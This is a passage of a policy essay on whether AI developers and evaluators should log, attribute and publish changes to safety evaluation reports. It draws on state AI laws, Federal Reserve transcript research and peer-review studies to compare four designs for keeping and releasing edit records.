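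Withdrawing the earlier versions does not appear to break California's law, which requires a developer to publish the modified framework but not to keep the old one online. But the promise of a changelog may be enforceable, because the law penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to archive every version of its system cards and log every corrected score, California could hold it to that promise too. The possibility of enforcement is a reason for outsiders to press for such promises and for a cautious legal department to keep them out of the framework.

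### Enforcement and federal law

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so The Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI of violating the law but could not sue it under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These sums are small for the companies subject to the strictest duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

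A regulator will find it hard to spot a misleading correction without help from inside the company. California's law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees could therefore report a score that they knew managers had lowered without good reason. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, but it is unlikely to show which evaluation a complaint concerned.

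Federal law could displace some of these duties. In March 2026, Cooley described the state laws as filling a gap left by the lack of federal legislation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme. The bill mainly concerns testing models before release, not correcting what developers have published.

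California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal testing agreement forbade a developer to disclose a result, the developer might not have to summarise that result in its transparency report. The White House has kept the terms of its testing programme secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has agreed to such a clause.

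## The case for and against publishing edit histories

The law leaves most choices about edit histories to developers and evaluators. They decide whether to record changes to a report, whether to identify who asked for them, and whether to release the record. They can keep a record without releasing it, as many companies do with their board minutes.

### Recording changes

The main argument for keeping a log is that nobody can reliably reconstruct one later. This argument rests on the assumptions that people forget why they changed a sentence and that somebody may eventually need to know. The dispute over the CDC's weekly reports supports both, since officials who worked on the same reports gave investigators conflicting accounts.

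A log can also show a publisher what it has changed. Zhu thinks many gaps in developers' changelogs fit "structural secrecy", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In an organisation of specialists, each person sees only part of the work. The staff who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. OpenAI's launch process could easily produce such gaps. According to Forlini, separate research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication, so the central team could receive a new score without learning why it changed.

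Zhu doesn't think mere oversight explains everything, because it doesn't explain why developers are less clear about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones. An organisation that wants to look good to outsiders would produce that pattern, whether or not anyone intended it.

Keeping a log takes little time compared with testing a model. If a draft attracts 150 comments and each takes three minutes to record, the whole log takes seven and a half hours.

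One objection is that a written log gives courts, legislators and leakers something to find, so careful people will make their requests by phone. Some will, but comparing the draft with the final text will still reveal the unexplained change. This won't work if the request comes before anyone has written the passage. If a developer mentions over lunch that a comparison with a rival would be unhelpful, the comparison may never appear in a draft.

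### Identifying who asked

Naming the source of an edit could deter people from slanting a report. This works only if reviewers care what outsiders think of them, somebody reads the entries, and readers can tell a slanted edit from a fair one. I expect the last condition to fail most often, because a reader who learns that the communications team softened a sentence still needs the evidence to judge whether the original was too strong. If readers assume the worst about every such edit, reviewers may stop pointing out real exaggerations.

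A record of edits can also protect an honest editor. In 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote a Wall Street Journal article attacking changes to a chapter of an IPCC report. Critics had compared the published chapter with an earlier draft and found that several passages about uncertainty were missing. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, replied that he had made the changes in response to comments from governments and other scientists, as the IPCC's rules required. Readers of the article could learn that Santer had changed the text, but they had no convenient way to see the comments behind each edit. With a public list of those comments, he could have answered much of the accusation immediately.

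Santer's experience also supports the objection to naming people, because the attacks targeted him personally. Reviewers at scientific journals also seem reluctant to be named. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, published in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues found that 35% of reviewers declined to take part when authors would learn their names, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. The quality of the reviews was about the same. A 2019 study by Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues found that when five Elsevier journals began publishing reviews beside the articles, only about 8% of reviewers agreed to publish their names. Publishing the reviews did not noticeably reduce people's willingness to write them.

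The reviewers therefore seem to have minded having their names published much more than having their comments published. This supports the default of naming offices in public and keeping most individuals' names in the private log.

### Releasing the record

People who relied on an earlier version of a report need to know what has changed. A company may have chosen a model because of a score that the developer has since lowered, or a regulator may have cited a risk rating that no longer appears. Many of these readers won't see the edit history, but journalists, auditors and people who maintain comparison tables can pass corrections on to them. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only a developer's current safety framework will treat every unannounced change as the new baseline. He advises researchers who grade frameworks to state which version they graded and to grade again after each revision.

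Publishing the record also makes deterrence possible, because outsiders can react only to entries they can see. Many officials oppose publication for this reason. James Madison thought that the delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 spoke more freely because they met in secret. OIRA made much the same argument when it told government auditors that disclosing informal edits could have a "chilling effect". The objection is sound only if people say useful things in private that they would not say in public, and if losing those contributions outweighs whatever disclosure improves. The best evidence on both points comes from the US Federal Reserve.

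### What happened when the Federal Reserve released its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. Only 12 members vote at a time, but all 19 join the discussion. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that nobody kept the recordings. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay.

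Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan warned Congress that publishing meeting transcripts would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the old transcripts survived, researchers could test his prediction by comparing how the same people spoke before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words.

Meade and Stasavage were the first to use the change in this way, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They studied meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found that members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposed interest rate, after allowing for economic conditions. As a check, they looked at the formal votes, which had been public throughout, and found that releasing the transcripts had not affected them.

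Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, counted each FOMC member's words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software to identify the topics. The table shows their results for the part of the meeting where members debate what to do about interest rates. Each figure is a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| In the policy debate | Average change per member | Additional change for a member with 20 fewer years at the Fed |
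|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17% (could be chance) |
| Statements | –16% | –34% |
| Questions | –29% | –52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

The first column of figures is less reliable because the economy and the committee's habits were changing anyway, and because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. The second column avoids most of these problems by comparing members within the same meeting. Publicity affected newer members most, as expected, since they have more to gain from impressing outsiders.

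Greenspan was therefore partly right. The debate became more scripted, and newer members used less dissenting language, but they also came better prepared. In the discussion of the economy earlier in the meeting, they cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to their senior colleagues. Other members, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newer members had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity.

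### Did the debate move elsewhere?

Greenspan also predicted that members would settle matters privately before the meeting. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) found some support for this in the memoir of Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002. Meyer described a lively exchange of views among the governors on the day before each committee meeting, followed by prepared speeches at the meeting. The regional presidents did not attend the earlier session.

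The pattern of disagreement fits his account. Swank and colleagues compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, counting only voting members. Governors disagreed aloud with Greenspan 17 times before the change and five times after it, a fall of 71%. Presidents did so 31 times before and 22 times after, a fall of 29%.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Meyer joined after the change, so he could not compare the two periods firsthand. Votes against Greenspan's proposals also fell, from 35 to 13, although votes had always been public. Members may have been resolving their differences in advance, or may have had less to disagree about. When Hansen and colleagues looked at the presidents alone, most of the changes in the policy debate were larger, so the governors' private sessions cannot explain all of them.

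*Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) covers a longer period, 1978 to 2007, and concludes that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did. The studies of the period from 1989 to 1997 cover only one chairman, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of publication, but they cannot show how much a different chairman would have mattered.

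### Did the Fed make worse decisions?

A less spontaneous committee could still reach better decisions. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) built a statistical model of the committee from 1970 to 2008 and estimated how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity made members more accurate when the economy needed lower interest rates and less accurate when it needed higher ones. Overall, publicity made correct recommendations more likely.

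In their explanation, members held back their own leanings towards high or low rates because they wanted to appear competent and unbiased. The people who edit an evaluation report often have leanings too, and deterring slanted edits means getting them to hold those leanings back. However, the result depends on assumptions about what members knew and wanted, which nobody can observe directly.

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) examines the committee's minutes, a summary the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting. The minutes describe how many members held a view without attributing most views to individuals. After 1993, the disagreement recorded in the minutes fell by half, but Ortiz and Rodrigo could not detect any change in how well it predicted economic growth. Adding it to a forecast based on public data reduced the forecast's errors by about 4%, on their measure.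 Disagreement measured from the transcripts, which name every speaker, did not improve forecasts over the shorter period the transcripts cover. Outsiders can therefore learn something useful from a summary without names, and soon enough to act on it.

### How far the Fed's experience applies

A comment log should inhibit people less than a transcript does. Reviewers usually write their comments after time to think, so there is less spontaneity to lose, and most of them aren't deciding what the results mean. Readers lose little if a developer's publicist becomes more reluctant to ask for a milder adjective. They would lose more if the evaluator's own scientists stopped voicing doubts to each other, so a public log should include reviewers' requests and leave out the authors' internal discussion.

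In other respects, the problem may be worse for AI evaluation reports than it was for the Fed. The Fed published transcripts after five years, while a log released with a report could embarrass someone the same day. The Fed's committee also had to keep meeting whatever Congress did, but a developer can stop inviting evaluators.

In a second trial at the *BMJ*, published in 2010, van Rooyen and colleagues told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online with the article. Those reviews were no better or worse than the others, but they took about 25 minutes longer to write. More than half of the reviewers approached had declined to take part. Journal reviewers seldom have millions of dollars at stake, so the trial is a better guide to how an evaluator's outside experts would respond to publication than to how a developer's lawyers would.

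Based on this evidence, I expect that reviewers would make fewer and more careful comments if the log were published, and would have some conversations off the record. The evidence doesn't suggest that they would stop giving useful advice.

### Too many entries, and Zhu's listing duty

Publishing every edit can hide an important change as effectively as omitting it. If an evaluator publishes 300 edits and 290 of them concern punctuation, few readers will find the one that lowered a risk rating.

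Zhu's proposed "enumeration duty", a legal requirement to list material changes, would address this problem for safety frameworks. Each entry would have to give the direction of the change in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft, for example, could not have reported only that it was "adjusting" its review interval.

The list does not have to be long. Describing each of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's largest revision in 30 words would take about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of the length of the account Anthropic published.

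Zhu's proposal has two weak points. The developer would decide which changes were material, so it could leave awkward ones off the list. Publishing a redline with the list would let readers find the omissions. Zhu also writes that a redline alone would satisfy the duty, but a redline doesn't label the direction of a change, and he warns that developers could use one to leave important edits unmarked among trivial ones. The duty should require both the list and the redline.

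The same idea would suit evaluation reports with some adjustment. For a score, the old and new values show the direction of the change. For a judgement, the publisher should state whether the new wording makes the model sound safer or more dangerous, or makes the evaluator sound more or less certain. When an edit does both, the publisher should describe each effect separately. Under the norm that Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI wants, publishers would also report what had changed about the test itself, which old and new scores alone would leave out.

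### Punishing people who admit mistakes

A publisher that lists its corrections gives rivals and journalists material to use against it. If a competitor makes as many mistakes but lists none, customers may conclude that the competitor is more careful. This argument holds only if readers punish an admitted error more than one they discover for themselves.

The coverage of GPT-6 Astra does not support that assumption. Fortune's headline said that OpenAI had "quietly" boosted some of its scores, and much of the suspicion came from the lack of an explanation. Forlini also mentioned a 2025 dispute in which Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 results by testing a version that the public couldn't use. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Episodes like that give people less reason to accept an unexplained change from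 any developer.

Scientists seem to suffer less when they report their own errors than when others expose them. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found in 2013 that retracting a paper usually reduced citations to the authors' earlier work, but not when the authors had reported the problem themselves. Customers may be less forgiving than scientists. Anthropic attached a note to its replacement chart for Claude Sonnet 5 and still drew a hostile article, although the writer mainly complained that the old chart was gone.

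A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage, because they would all have a list of corrections. Readers should also compare the number of corrections with the number of published results, since ten corrections among 1,000 results is a better record than three among 50.

### Publishing less in the first place

The objection I find hardest to answer is that developers may respond to a strict rule by publishing less. They choose most of what goes into a system card, and they give outside evaluators access largely voluntarily. A company that expects every later change to cause trouble could leave out detailed results or refuse to let an evaluator publish, so readers would have a complete record of changes to a report that contained much less information.

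METR's editing of its Hugging Face report showed that evaluators already take this risk seriously. A more drastic possibility is closure, which happened to the office that ran the EPA's chemical assessments, although nobody has shown that disclosing comments was the reason.

Legal minimums such as California's help a little, but they don't cover most of what a system card contains. A better safeguard is to start with rules that put little burden on honest developers, such as printing the old score beside the new one, and to watch whether reports get shorter. If they do, readers have to weigh the lost information against what the edit history adds, and a missing evaluation will usually matter more than a missing log entry.

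### Four designs

The table compares four ways of keeping and releasing the record. It assumes that people follow the rules of each design.

| Design | Main cost | A developer gets a finding softened before release | A publisher changes a score after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log only | A few hours of staff time per report | Recorded, but outsiders don't learn of it | Recorded, but outsiders may not notice |
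| Log open to an auditor | The auditor's fees, and secure access to drafts | The auditor can find it and report it | The auditor can find it and check the reason |
| Public changelog with redlines | Time to write the entries, and some embarrassment | Missed, because the public has no earlier version | Readers can see it at once |
| Full release of drafts after a delay | Removing secrets from every draft, and less candid comments | Readers can see it, but late | Readers can see it, but no sooner than the delay allows |

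An internal log is worth keeping even if nobody outside the organization reads it, because staff can use it to catch their own mistakes. But it does little to deter a senior manager who controls the log and wants a slanted edit.

An auditor solves that problem without publishing anything confidential. The auditor should receive the log and every draft, then match the differences between drafts to the log entries. Even a partial check is useful. If five of 100 differences have no entry, an auditor who examines 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one. The public still has to trust the auditor, so the developer should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor on its own.

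A public changelog with redlines is the cheapest design that readers can check for themselves, but it only records changes made after the report's release. Adding a private, audited log would cover earlier changes too. Keeping both would cost more than keeping either one alone, though the evaluator could write most of the public entries from the private log.

Releasing the drafts gives outsiders the most to examine, but readers would also need the comments to learn who asked for each change and why. Reviewers who must answer for their edits within a year have more reason to be fair than those who may have changed jobs long before publication, but they also have more reason to be guarded. The Fed's five-year delay would be far too long for customers choosing an AI model, since developers replace their leading models within months. A delay of one or two years would still be too long for most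 customers, but short enough for the published edits to affect the next negotiation between a developer and an evaluator.

Delayed release suits a government institute better than a private evaluator. The public has a stronger claim to know how officials changed a scientific finding, and an institute can adopt delayed release for its own department's comments without any developer's agreement. It would have to handle developers' comments separately, under the terms of its access.
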